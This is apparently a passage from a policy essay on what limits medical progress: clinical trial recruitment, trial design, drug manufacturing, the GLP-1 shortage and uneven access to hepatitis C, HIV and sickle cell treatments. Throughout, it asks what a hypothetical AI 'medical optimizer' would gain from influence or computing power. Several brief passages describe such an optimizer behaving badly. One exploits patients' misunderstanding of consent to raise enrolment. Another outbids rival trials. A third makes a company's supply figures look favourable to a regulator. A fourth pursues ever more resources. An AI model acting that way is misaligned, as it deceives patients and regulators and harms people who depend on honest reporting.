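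Fewer than 5 percent of American cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, though more than 70 percent are willing to, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan for faster trials. People who say in a survey that they're willing may not enroll, but the gap suggests that reluctance isn't the main problem.

### Where the patients go missing

Joseph Unger and colleagues (2019) combined 13 studies of almost 9,000 cancer patients. About 56 in every 100 were treated at a place that had no suitable trial. Another 22 failed the entry criteria, 15 were eligible but didn't join, and 8 enrolled. In 2021, the team reported that about 55 percent of patients accept when offered a cancer trial. Together, the two results imply that about 7 of the 15 who were eligible but didn't join refused an offer, and 8 never got one.

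The table shows how many would enrol if one thing changed and the other rates held.

| Change | Enrolled out of 100 patients |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Every eligible patient gets an offer | 13 |
| Everyone who gets an offer accepts | 15 |
| Nobody fails the entry criteria | 16 |
| Every hospital has a suitable trial | 18 |

This rough arithmetic suggests that a medical optimizer able to persuade every patient to join would gain less than one that got hospitals to open more trials. If it made every other change but left patients' answers as they are, 55 in 100 would enrol.

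Hospitals are slow to open trials partly because of paperwork. After the FDA's 30-day review, ethics review and contract negotiation can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols, according to HHS. In trials without federal money, dozens of hospitals may each have their own ethics board review the same document. Doctors get little or no pay for explaining trials and referring patients to them. Patients may live far from the nearest site, and some risk losing Medicaid if they accept payment for taking part.

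Even motivated patients have trouble finding a trial. *Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information* (Seliger and Stillman, 2025) describes how Jake Seliger, who was dying of tongue cancer, and his wife, Bess Stillman, asked ten physicians to search the government's trial register for him. Each physician sent back five trials, and no trial appeared on two lists. The couple hired a consultant, but had to drop two of the trials she found because of entry criteria that the register didn't mention.

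Some entry criteria protect patients, while others seem to be kept out of habit. Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) used AI and the records of about 61,000 people with lung cancer to simulate completed trials under different criteria. Dropping the criteria that made little difference more than doubled the number of eligible patients on average, without making the drugs look less effective. Researchers used computing power to find the unnecessary criteria, but sponsors and ethics boards would still have to agree to drop them.

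Distrust keeps other people out of trials, and some of it is deserved. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe how the disease progressed. Trials also compete for the same patients. An optimizer that filled its own trial by outbidding other trials for a hospital's attention might delay a better drug.

### A better drug needs fewer patients

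An optimizer can also reduce the number of patients it needs. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo on a pain scale. The standardised effect, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' scores vary. Each group then needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

patients. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for false positives, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

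| Standardised effect | Patients per group | Months to fill both groups at 10 patients a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 78 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 5 |

Doubling a treatment's effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to a quarter. That saves as much time as persuading hospitals to recruit four times as fast, without any rule changes. For a disease with no good treatment and a quick way to measure improvement, using computing power and laboratories to find a more effective treatment could therefore replace much of the influence that would otherwise be useful to an optimizer.

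A more effective drug can be tested on fewer patients, but the reduction is smaller once a good treatment exists. Researchers often can't ethically give patients a placebo then, so they compare the new drug with the old one. If the old drug improves outcomes by 0.6 standard deviations over placebo and the new one by 0.8, the difference is only 0.2, and each group needs 392 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it.

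Detecting rare harms also requires large trials, however well the drug works. If none of 25 treated patients has a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 11 percent. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

Trials for slow diseases need time as well as patients. In the osteoporosis trials that Teslo describes, researchers would have to wait for people on placebo to break bones even if the drug were perfect. Very rare diseases may have fewer than 50 patients in a whole country. Persuading local hospitals can't supply more, so the optimizer would need foreign hospitals to join or a regulator to accept a comparison with past patients.

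### The RECOVERY trial

Institutions can supply patients quickly when they cooperate. In March 2020, doctors were treating COVID with many drugs that nobody had properly tested against it. Oxford professors Peter Horby and Martin Landray designed a trial called RECOVERY to test several of these drugs at once in ordinary British hospitals. The first patient joined nine days after the first draft of the protocol.

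The protocol was short and added little work for overworked staff. A doctor or nurse obtained consent and entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of the drugs. Staff later filled in one brief form, and National Health Service (NHS) records supplied much of the rest. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. The researchers could add or drop a drug without setting up a new trial.

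The trial also had official backing. Regulators and an ethics committee approved it within days. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations wrote to NHS doctors, urging them to enrol patients in RECOVERY and two other national trials and discouraging them from using unproven drugs outside trials. Publicly funded research nurses already worked in the hospitals, and the health service paused much of its other research to free them.

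By early June, 175 hospitals had enrolled more than 11,000 patients. That month the trial reported three results:

- Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that the FDA had authorised for emergency use against COVID, did not save lives: 27.0 percent of patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25.0 percent on usual care. The FDA withdrew its authorisation ten days after the announcement.
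- Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s, reduced deaths from 25.7 to 22.9 percent. Among patients on ventilators, deaths fell from 41.4 to 29.3 percent. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have done worse.
- Lopinavir–ritonavir, an HIV treatment, made no difference to deaths.

The NHS began using dexamethasone on the day of the announcement. NHS England later estimated that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021.

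Dexamethasone's average effect was small, so clever drug design could not have replaced these patients. The researchers planned for about 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care, enough to reliably detect a fall in deaths from 20 to 16 percent. American hospitals also had plenty of COVID patients, but mostly failed to pool them. By August 2020, they had given blood plasma from recovered patients to more than 70,000 people in a programme that couldn't show whether the plasma worked, because it had no comparison group. RECOVERY found no benefit in a randomised comparison of about 11,500 patients. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA estimated in 2021 that only about 5 percent of the treatment groups in COVID trials were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer.

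RECOVERY had unusual advantages. The pandemic filled hospitals with eligible patients, the drugs' side effects were already known, and the main result took only four weeks. But pausing other research delayed treatments for other diseases. An Alzheimer's trial could copy the short forms and the official letter, but its results would still take years.

### Rules for a faster start

Several governments now compete to start trials quickly. Under Australia's notification scheme, a trial can begin less than 70 days after the sponsor submits its final protocol, according to HHS. China has added a 30-working-day review route for selected innovative drugs. CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025) explains on behalf of the drug regulator that sponsors who use this route must promise that the first Chinese participant will sign a consent form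 within 12 weeks. The promise is required only for the fast route, although HHS presents it as a general Chinese requirement.

In Britain, setting up trials faster has not been enough to bring more patients into them. The average time to set up a commercial trial fell to 100 days in the first quarter of 2026, from 153 a year earlier, and all 24 trials in that quarter met the 150-day goal (Department of Health and Social Care, *Faster clinical trials bring cutting-edge treatments to patients*, 2026). Yet the number of people in industry trials in the NHS fell for the fifth year running, from 19,092 in 2024/25 (*UK industry clinical trials*, by the drug industry's trade body, ABPI) to 17,618 in the latest count (Marshall, *Industry clinical trial participation in the NHS falls for fifth year*, 2026).

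The government measures a trial's start-up time only until the first patient joins at the first hospital. Capsul News' *UK Trial Approvals Get Faster as Industry Enrollment Falls* (2026) quotes the ABPI's complaint of long delays between the first site opening and the last. The ABPI also reports that, according to companies, British hospitals agree to recruit fewer patients than hospitals elsewhere in Europe. Some of the fall in industry enrollment may reflect smaller trials, which would be no loss. But an optimizer scored on start-up times could meet its target and still leave most trials short of patients.

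The United States launched Operation TrialBlazer in June 2026. As part of the plan, HHS is considering a rule that would let one ethics board review a trial for all its hospitals, and it may have doctors' record systems search the trial register during a visit. It also wants to reduce patients' costs. *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) reports that in September the department added a five-year programme to fund trials that need fewer patients and a separate project that uses AI to help new hospitals open trials. The programme's manager hopes to cut the cost of a drug's clinical development tenfold, but neither effort has results yet. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, which sells AI for trial design, says that faster regulation doesn't fix a badly designed trial. HHS's own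 figures partly support him, since they show that sponsors could have wholly or partly avoided 45 percent of the changes they made to trial plans.

### Matching patients by computer

AI is already good at reading entry criteria. Qiao Jin and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (2024) built TrialGPT, which uses a language model to compare a patient's notes with each criterion of a trial. It judged 87.3 percent of the criteria correctly in a sample of about 1,000, close to the doctors' accuracy, and cut screening time by about 43 percent. But many of the patient summaries were invented, which makes the test easier than one using real hospital records.

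In a later experiment with real patients, Ozan Unlu and colleagues (2025) at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, randomly assigned 4,476 possible candidates for a heart failure trial to screening by staff alone or by staff with an AI tool. Staff with the tool found 458 eligible patients and enrolled 35 during the study, compared with 284 found and 19 enrolled by staff alone. The tool nearly doubled enrolment, but fewer than one in twelve of the eligible patients found with it had joined by the end. The rest still had to be contacted, offered a convenient appointment and given a reason to join.

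### What influence may not do

Joining a trial requires informed consent, which means patients must understand what they are agreeing to, choose freely and be able to leave. Russell's imagined cancer machine solved its shortage of trial patients by ignoring consent. An optimizer could also get around consent less noticeably. Steven Joffe and colleagues (2001) surveyed 207 people in cancer trials. Ninety percent were satisfied with how they had given consent, but 70 percent didn't recognise that the treatment was unproven. An agent rewarded for enrolment could gain from leaving that mistake uncorrected, without having to lie.

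The effect of paying participants is harder to judge. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2021) randomly varied how much they offered people to join two real trials. In a trial about quitting smoking, 22 percent agreed to join without payment and 47 percent agreed for $500, but payment made no clear difference in the other trial. The researchers found no sign in either trial that money made people overlook the risks. Results might differ with larger sums or poorer patients. The US health department's inspector general is now considering legal protection for some payments to participants, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA moves to accelerate US clinical development*.

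Seliger and Stillman argue that the present rules also disrespect consent by stopping dying people from accepting risks they understand. They want the FDA to let companies sell promising drugs to patients with fatal diseases who can't get into a trial, once early safety studies are done. That would help some of these patients, but if eligibility were loosely defined, fewer people would join a randomised trial in which they might not get the drug.

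Patients decide whether to join a trial, and an optimizer should leave that decision to them. However, hospitals and health services determine whether most patients are offered a trial at all. Open influence over those institutions, along with funding for staff, would probably do the most to increase the supply of patients. Computing power takes priority over influence only when it can produce a drug with a large effect that shows quickly.

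## Is manufacturing limited by institutions or by physical capacity?

A trial of 1,000 people who each take 100 milligrams of a drug a day uses about 37 kilograms of it in a year. Supplying a million patients at the same dose takes about 37 tonnes. Manufacturers call this increase scale-up. They have to do it without changing the product, because the trial results hold only for what the volunteers took.

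### Pills, injections and living cells

Most pills contain a small molecule, which chemists build in a series of reactions. A reaction that works in a flask can overheat in a large tank or produce new impurities, so engineers often have to redesign it. Once the equipment is running, the company validates the process by making several full-size batches and showing that they match. It also stores samples for about a year to show that the drug remains stable. Regulators require the storage test, but they could not shorten it by working faster.

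A company can save years by converting an existing production line instead of building a new plant. In BioSpace's *Drugmakers Push FDA To Extend Support to Existing Facilities*, Kevin Webb of the API Innovation Center says conversion takes one to two years and a couple of million dollars, compared with ten years and $700 million to $1 billion for a new plant. An executive at the manufacturer B. Braun says a new plant takes five to seven years and a new line three to five. These are general figures from people who want more support for existing plants. The largest plants cost far more. In 2025, Eli Lilly announced a $6.5 billion factory in Houston for small-molecule ingredients and expected to open it within five years.

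Biologics are harder to make because they come from living cells. Workers grow the cells in tanks, separate the drug from everything else the cells produce, and put it into vials or pens in sterile rooms. A small change in temperature or nutrients can alter the product. Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug Ozempic and its obesity drug Wegovy, is a borderline case because US law treats it as an ordinary drug, but yeast make most of the molecule.

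For semaglutide, filling the pens was harder to scale than making the active ingredient. A patient who injects 2.4 milligrams of Wegovy a week needs 125 milligrams a year, so one kilogram supplies about 8,000 people for a year. They also need 416,000 sterile single-dose pens. In 2024, Novo Nordisk announced a $4.1 billion filling plant in North Carolina, which it expected to finish between 2027 and 2029.

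Some cancer treatments use the patient's own immune cells. A hospital extracts the cells and ships them to a factory, where technicians insert a gene that makes them attack the cancer, grow them for a week or two, test them and send them back. Each patient's cells form a separate batch with its own tests, so a factory can't treat more patients by using a bigger tank. It needs more clean rooms and trained technicians. After the myeloma treatment Abecma came out in 2021, Taxiarchis Kourelis and colleagues surveyed 17 American hospitals and found that patients waited a median of six months for a manufacturing slot. About a quarter died or entered hospice care without getting one.

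Plants for these therapies can be smaller. AstraZeneca budgeted $300 million for one in Maryland in 2024, and Kite got FDA approval for its own Maryland plant in 2022, three years after announcing it. But validation is difficult. According to *Technical and regulatory challenges in cell therapy products*, companies often change their process between the trials and commercial production, and then can't show that the two versions perform alike. The FDA can also hold back a therapy over small gaps in the paperwork. Rocket Pharmaceuticals makes Kresladi from the stem cells of patients with a deadly immune disorder, and all nine children in its trial survived. The agency still refused to approve it in 2024 and requested more manufacturing information, which Citeline's *Quality Issues Star In US FDA Complete Response Letter Trio* describes as limited.

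### How often factories hold up approval

In July 2025, the FDA began publishing its letters refusing applications. PRV Watch's *CRL Dashboard* (2025) counted 284 refusals in the first release, which covered 2020 to 2024. Of these, 58 percent cited factory inspections, 43 percent product quality and 28 percent clinical evidence, and one letter could cite several problems. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* combined the manufacturing categories to get its 74 percent figure.

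These shares overstate the problem because every letter in that release concerned a product that the FDA later approved, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025). A company can usually repair a factory but often can't rescue a drug that failed its trial, so manufacturing faults are overrepresented in these letters. The pandemic also kept inspectors away from many plants in those years, which may have added to the count.

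The consultancy RSM has since reviewed more than 300 letters, including some for products still unapproved. Among the 219 products that eventually won approval, manufacturing and quality problems accounted for 90 refusals, or 41 percent. An older study by Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA, which included products that never won approval, found that manufacturing or labelling problems explained 15 percent of 151 unsuccessful first applications, according to IntuitionLabs. If the true share lies between these two figures, manufacturing caused three to eight of the 19 refusals the FDA's drug centre issued in 2025.

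RSM found that products refused mainly over manufacturing were delayed by a median of over 21 months, about twice as long as a full FDA review. Such refusals may also be getting more common for biologics. Citeline's *Facility Deficiencies Drive Rising CRL Rates For CDER Biologics* describes an FDA analysis in which inspection problems were the fastest-growing factor in refusals. One reason was that inspectors often examined a contract factory for only one of the many products it made.

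European regulators seem to refuse drugs for different reasons. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* found clinical concerns in every application refused from 2021 to 2025, and manufacturing problems only alongside them. But manufacturing problems were more common in applications that companies withdrew before a decision, so Europe may have the same problems and record them differently.

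### The GLP-1 shortage

The FDA added Wegovy to its shortage list in March 2022, nine months after approving it, and Ozempic in August. FDA's *Declaratory Order* (2025) declared both shortages over on 21 February 2025. The main cause was a surge in demand, but a factory fault had also reduced supply. In December 2021, Novo said a contractor had stopped filling Wegovy syringes because of problems with manufacturing standards.

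Novo had plenty of money to spend on the shortage. It ran its plants around the clock and, in a statement reproduced by BioPharma Boardroom, put its American investment at $6.5 billion in a single year. It also paid $11 billion for three filling plants from the contractor Catalent. Yet little of this spending can have ended the shortage. Novo completed the Catalent purchase only two months before the shortage ended and expected extra filling capacity from 2026, and the North Carolina plant was years from opening. The extra pens must have come mostly from lines that Novo had ordered or hired before then.

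A legal exception added supply sooner by letting American pharmacies make what is essentially a copy of a drug while it is on the shortage list. Many did so with semaglutide. The FDA doesn't review these copies, and it warned of dosing errors that had put some patients in hospital. When it declared the shortage over, it gave pharmacies 60 days to stop and larger compounding facilities 90 days. The compounders' trade association sued, according to McDermott's *Semaglutide Shortage Resolved*.

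The FDA based its decision to end the exception largely on Novo's confidential figures for its stock, output and expected demand. It also heard from pharmacies and patients, some of whom still couldn't get the approved drugs, but judged their information too limited to outweigh the company's. The legal test is only whether national supply meets national demand. Because the decision removed Novo's competitors, an optimizer working for Novo's shareholders could have profited from making the company's figures look good.

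A different pen could have eased the shortage without a new factory. An Ozempic pen holds at least four weekly doses, while an American Wegovy pen held one. Novo sold a four-dose Wegovy pen in Europe, which would have cut the number of pens needed in the United States to a quarter. To sell it there, Novo would have needed both the FDA's approval and suitable filling lines.

The purchase of the Catalent plants also affected patients with other diseases. One of the three plants, in Bloomington, Indiana, filled vials for several companies. FDA staff who inspected it in the summer of 2025 raised concerns including "hair, pests, bacteria, and equipment failures" (Pharma Manufacturing, *FDA hits Novo Nordisk Indiana site with ‘official action indicated’ letter*). The agency then refused to approve Regeneron's blood cancer drug odronextamab and, in September, Scholar Rock's apitegromab, a treatment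 for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. Scholar Rock said the faults weren't specific to its drug (Fierce Pharma, *FDA rejects Scholar Rock's SMA drug*). The company dropped the Bloomington plant from its application and won approval a year after the refusal (Fidler, 2026, *Scholar Rock SMA drug approved by FDA*).

Scholar Rock could have lost much less time, with the FDA's standard unchanged, if it had already had a second approved filling line. The wait looks like an institutional delay because an official could have ended it by signing an approval, but patients would then have injected a drug from a plant with bacteria in it.

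### What the state bought in 2020, and what it commanded

Five years earlier, the Bloomington plant had filled COVID vaccines for Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to develop and manufacture them quickly. Vaccine companies normally wait for phase III results before they invest in factories, because most vaccine trials fail. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) describes how the government paid them to invest earlier, by ordering at least 100 million doses of each of six vaccines and paying some of the money before anyone knew which would work. Moderna, which had never sold a product, received a $1.5 billion contract in August 2020. The price was $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January.

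Pfizer and Moderna had each delivered over 90 million doses by the end of March 2021, but three of the six vaccines still had no FDA authorisation at the end of that year. Bown cites an estimate that the government should have spent more than three times its $18 billion and backed 27 candidates, because ending the pandemic sooner was worth so much.

Paying for factories early could speed up ordinary drugs too. Norstella's success rates imply that a drug entering phase III has about an even chance of approval (0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.51). If a company started building a $1 billion plant at that point, about half the time it would lose up to $1 billion, depending on how much it could reuse. If the drug succeeded, starting early could save years of waiting for a factory. An optimizer with enough money could do this without having to persuade a regulator.

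The government also used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to give its vaccine orders a priority rating. Suppliers had to fill rated orders before others, at the same price, and vaccine companies had to use the rating when they bought materials. A navy captain in the programme compared the ratings to "head-of-the-line" privileges, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service.

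Giving one company's orders a priority rating can delay another's. Pfizer refused a rating in July 2020, then had trouble getting materials, perhaps because suppliers filled its rivals' orders first, and asked for one in December. Rated orders also forced Catalent to break a contract to fill vials of Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. Bown suspects that the ratings may have prolonged shortages, because suppliers who couldn't raise prices had less reason to expand. The government could do little to force them to expand, since a company had to accept rated orders only up to the amount it had sold in the past two years. Funding did add capacity in some cases. For example, the supplier Cytiva received a $32 million contract to make more of the bags, nutrients and tanks in which vaccine makers grow cells.

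Officials also helped with shortages of skilled workers. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that they sped up visas for foreign technicians and requested 16 military staff to check quality at two plants until the companies could hire their own. Even so, companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a third of what they owed by the end of March. At one plant, items that used to arrive within a week took 4 to 12 weeks.

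Money and authority did not guarantee a competent factory. The government had reserved an Emergent BioSolutions plant for two of the vaccines. Poor manufacturing practices shut it for four months in 2021, and about 300 million doses reportedly had to be destroyed because they were contaminated or expired. Merck agreed to fill one of the vaccines instead, but its plant needed seven months to start. European factories overtook American ones in May and made 2.5 billion doses that year, compared with 1 billion in the United States. Bown points out that Pfizer and Moderna had little reason to build enough capacity for the whole world, since much of it would sit idle after the pandemic.

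### Is the economy too small?

*Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that faster drug discovery and better trials would not remove the main obstacle, which is that the world economy is too small to support the most powerful treatments. Nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because it needs liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers, which other industries had to develop first. Penicillin was discovered in 1928 but helped few people until the 1940s, when engineers who had learned to make explosives, aviation fuel and rubber in bulk applied their skills to making it.

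The three expect the same of treatments that could extend life past 120, such as repairing cells molecule by molecule. They conclude that AI workers throughout the economy would do more for health than AI medical researchers. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI agents that automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Still, the MRI example is hard to rebut.

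If they are right, a medical optimizer has more reason to seek energy, factories and labour than influence over health bodies. That would not make it safer, because an optimizer that needs the FDA to accept one application can stop when it succeeds, while one that needs a larger economy can always use more resources, much as Omohundro predicted of AI systems in general.

Penicillin supports their view less than it first appears to. American output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, nearly 80-fold, while the economy grew by less than a tenth. This required a large existing chemical industry, but the sudden increase came from better production methods and from a government that chose companies, gave them priority for materials and helped pay for plants. An optimizer trying to end ageing over the next century should care a great deal about the size of the economy,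 but one trying to get an existing drug to patients within five years would gain more from redirecting existing factories.

Many of those factories are underused. BioSpace cites a survey in which American sites reported that they could make nearly 30 billion more doses a year without new buildings, with almost 60 percent of the idle capacity ready within a year. Many of these production lines probably can't handle biologics or living cells. For simpler drugs, though, the limit is often the lack of a buyer who will pay enough to cover the cost.

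The direct evidence that regulators cause delays is weaker. FDA Law Blog's *Onshoring Drug Manufacturing* (2025) reports that several speakers at a 2025 FDA meeting about new American plants said their greatest challenge was getting predictable procedures, rather than the science. Companies that want lighter procedures have an interest in saying this, but the FDA partly agrees with them. Under its PreCheck pilot, FDA staff review a plant's design, equipment and quality system before it opens, so that the owner can correct mistakes while they are still cheap to fix.

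Drug companies and their contractors control most of manufacturing capacity, because they decide when to build and how many spare lines to keep. They can expand capacity by spending money years before the demand arrives, and good engineering lets them build more with the same money. If no company would profit from spare capacity, as with capacity kept for a pandemic, an optimizer would need influence over a government's budget. Influence over the FDA would help less, mainly by bringing earlier advice and prompter inspections, and the optimizer could ask for both openly.

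## Why do existing cures fail to reach patients?

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly scars the liver and can cause cancer and death. Since 2013, doctors have had pills called direct-acting antivirals, which cure more than 95 percent of patients in two or three months, and factories can make plenty of them. Yet the World Health Organization's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* estimates that 47 million people had the infection in 2024 and that it killed about 240,000 that year. Only 20 percent of the people eligible for treatment since 2015 had received it.

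The United States is doing badly too, with 2.5 to 4 million people still infected with hepatitis C. Pharmacies dispensed 185,677 courses of treatment in 2015 but only 68,523 in 2025, according to research described in CIDRAP's *Hepatitis C is curable*. The 2025 figure leaves out prisons, but it roughly equals the number of new infections, so the number of people infected hardly falls. Meeting national elimination targets would take about 260,000 courses a year.

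### Where the patients are lost

Hepatitis C causes no symptoms at first, and only half of infected Americans may know they have it. About a third of those who know get timely treatment, according to Roll Call's *Immigration debate, upfront costs are hurdles for hepatitis C bill* (2026). Out of 100 infected people, then, about 50 know and 17 start treatment promptly. Diagnosing all 100 would raise the number treated promptly to 33 if nothing else changed, while promptly treating everyone who already knows would raise it to 50. Mass screening might add less than this suggests, since fewer than 20 percent of people diagnosed that way receive the drugs, according to CIDRAP.

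Symum, Hoots and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Care Cascade Outcome Measures for Hepatitis C*, followed insured American adults through each step. A first test usually looks for antibodies, which remain after the virus has gone, so a second test has to look for the virus itself. About 10 percent of people with signs of past or present infection never had the second test. Of every 100 who did have an active infection:

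- 64 did not start treatment within a year, though 14 of them later tested clear, perhaps because their bodies had fought off the virus.
- 26 started treatment and later tested clear.
- 8 started treatment but never came back for a test.
- 1 started treatment and still had the virus.

The drugs themselves explain almost none of the failure. In the study, half of patients with commercial insurance started treatment, compared with a third of those on Medicaid. All of them had kept their insurance for over a year, so people without stable coverage probably do worse.

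Price was a large part of the problem at first. Gilead launched the first of these drugs, sofosbuvir, at $84,000 a course. Many state Medicaid programmes responded by paying only for patients who had advanced liver disease, had stopped drinking and using drugs, or were seeing a liver specialist, according to POZ. Most states have since loosened those rules, and cheaper drugs have arrived, but the number of courses has kept falling. Many older patients who were already seeing a doctor have been treated. Those still untreated are more often young, and many inject drugs or lack stable housing.

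Prisons hold many people with hepatitis C but have little financial reason to treat them. Adam Beckman and colleagues (2016) found that in 41 states, fewer than 1 percent of prisoners known to have hepatitis C were being treated at the start of 2015. Medicaid generally doesn't pay for prisoners' care, so the prison has to buy the drugs. If an untreated prisoner's liver fails ten years after release, somebody else pays for the transplant. Private insurers face a milder version of this problem because their customers switch to other insurers.

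The Veterans Health Administration gets more of the savings from a cure because it often looks after its patients for life. AASLD (2025), the liver specialists' society, cites the agency, the Cherokee Nation and the federal prison system as evidence that elimination is possible. The society has a stake in this claim because it is lobbying for a national programme, but the veterans' agency has cured more than 100,000 people.

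### What changed when governments negotiated

Egypt had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, largely because health workers had reused needles in a campaign against a parasitic disease. In 2014, Gilead agreed to sell Egypt the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir for $900 a course, about 1 percent of the American price. Egyptian companies later made copies for less than $100. The government then screened almost 50 million people in seven months. Imam Waked and colleagues (2020) calculated that finding and curing one patient cost about $131. The share of Egyptians with the infection fell from 10 percent to 0.38 percent in just over a decade.

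Cheap drugs would have achieved much less without the screening. Pakistan also had low-cost copies, but in a 2019–2020 survey of Sindh province, only 41 percent of adults who needed treatment had ever been tested, and 26 percent had received the drugs (*Hepatitis C virus cascade of care among adults in Sindh province, Pakistan*). Most of those who went untreated had never been diagnosed. Among those who had tested positive, 69 percent said they had received treatment, about twice the American rate.

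In 2015, the Australian government switched to a fixed fee, agreeing to pay drug companies about A$1 billion over five years for as many courses of hepatitis C drugs as patients needed. When a payer buys each course separately, every new patient adds to the bill. Under a fixed fee, the drugs for one more patient cost nothing extra, so the payer has a reason to look for patients. Suerie Moon and Elise Erickson (2019) estimated that the deal would cost about A$9,600 per patient. Roughly 33,000 Australians started treatment in 2016, but only about 8,000 did in 2020, partly because the remaining patients were harder to find.

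Louisiana made a similar deal for its Medicaid patients and prisoners in 2019. Samantha Auty and colleagues (2021) found that the deal increased Medicaid prescriptions by more than 500 percent, while Washington State's version led to no clear increase. A payment scheme seems to work only if someone also uses it to bring in patients.

A bill in Congress would copy Louisiana's approach nationally. Its sponsor, Bill Cassidy, is well placed to promote it, as a liver doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee. The programme would cost about $10 billion up front, against estimated savings of $6.6 billion over ten years from preventing liver failure, cancer and transplants. Yet the bill has not moved since June 2025. In Roll Call's *Cassidy’s hepatitis C bill delayed over CBO score* (2026), Cassidy blames a disappointing cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office. The office's estimates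 usually cover ten years, but hepatitis C often takes decades to destroy a liver, so some of the savings come too late to count. The parties also disagree about whether undocumented immigrants should get the drugs. An optimizer could honestly help with the cost estimate by supplying a better forecast, but that would not settle the disagreement over immigrants.

### HIV prevention at $40 a year

Lenacapavir, another Gilead drug, is a twice-yearly injection that gives almost complete protection against HIV. When the FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025, its American list price was $28,218 a year. Gilead had already licensed six manufacturers to make royalty-free copies for 120 mostly poorer countries. Donors then backed early production to bring the price down to $40 a year, about one seven-hundredth of the American list price. The first copies reached Zambia in November 2026, a year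 after Gilead's own product arrived in the region, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026).

Price is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was for hepatitis C, at least in the countries the licences cover. The licences exclude Brazil and several other Latin American countries where people volunteered for a trial of the drug.

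Delivery has been slower. By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). About 1.3 million people catch HIV each year. More people should receive the drug now that generic copies are arriving, but clinics still need staff to test people and give the injections. International HIV aid fell by 18 percent in 2025, and local community groups were among the first to lose funding. In countries where gay men risk arrest, these groups may be the only ones that can reach those men. An optimizer that had persuaded Gilead to license the drug would still have needed to persuade donor governments to keep paying for clinics.

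### A $2.2 million treatment for sickle cell disease

Sickle cell disease is an inherited disorder that stiffens red blood cells, causing severe pain and organ damage. The FDA approved two gene therapies for it in December 2023. Casgevy, from Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, costs $2.2 million, and Lyfgenia costs $3.1 million. About 100,000 Americans have the disease, and Medicaid covers roughly half of them, according to a letter to Congress from the American Society of Hematology (2026) and other groups. Vertex estimated at launch that about 16,000 were ill enough to qualify for Casgevy. Treating them all with Casgevy at list price would cost about $35 billion.

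By autumn 2025, doctors had referred nearly 300 people worldwide for Casgevy, but only about 165 had completed a first cell collection and only 39 had received the treatment (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2025). These numbers include patients with sickle cell disease and patients with beta thalassemia, a related blood disorder. Cost explains only part of the delay. Patients often need several cell collections, wait months while a factory edits their cells, and then have chemotherapy that can leave them infertile. Some patients would refuse the treatment even if it were free. More families now face that choice because the FDA extended Casgevy to children as young as two in July (FDA, 2026).

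The US government now negotiates with both makers on behalf of state Medicaid programmes. Under the Cell and Gene Therapy Access Model, the companies give discounts and pay back more if a treatment doesn't work as promised. Thirty-three states have joined. Coverage still doesn't guarantee easy access. The Maryland Department of Health's *Cell and Gene Therapy for Sickle Cell Disease* lists only two hospitals where the state's Medicaid patients can go. Virginia widened its Medicaid coverage this year, but Wang (2026), *Virginia budget expands Medicaid access to sickle cell gene therapy*, reports that doctors there describe the process of getting treatment as long and difficult.

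A few such patients could ruin a small insurer, so some experts want all American insurers to share the cost. *Experts Pitch National Risk Pool to Fund Gene Therapy Access* (Shaw, 2026) reports an early estimate of 11 cents per insured person per month for sickle cell disease. If the pool covered 300 million people, that would raise about $400 million a year, enough for 180 treatments at Casgevy's list price. At that rate, treating 16,000 people would take almost 90 years, so the estimate must assume large discounts or very few patients.

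### Are new treatments generally used?

Amodei argues that medicine has a better record than most technologies because drugs "generally are successfully deployed and used" once developed. Hepatitis C drugs support this view if success is measured by sales. They made Gilead a fortune, and American pharmacies have dispensed about 1.3 million courses since 2013. But a larger number of Americans still have the disease.

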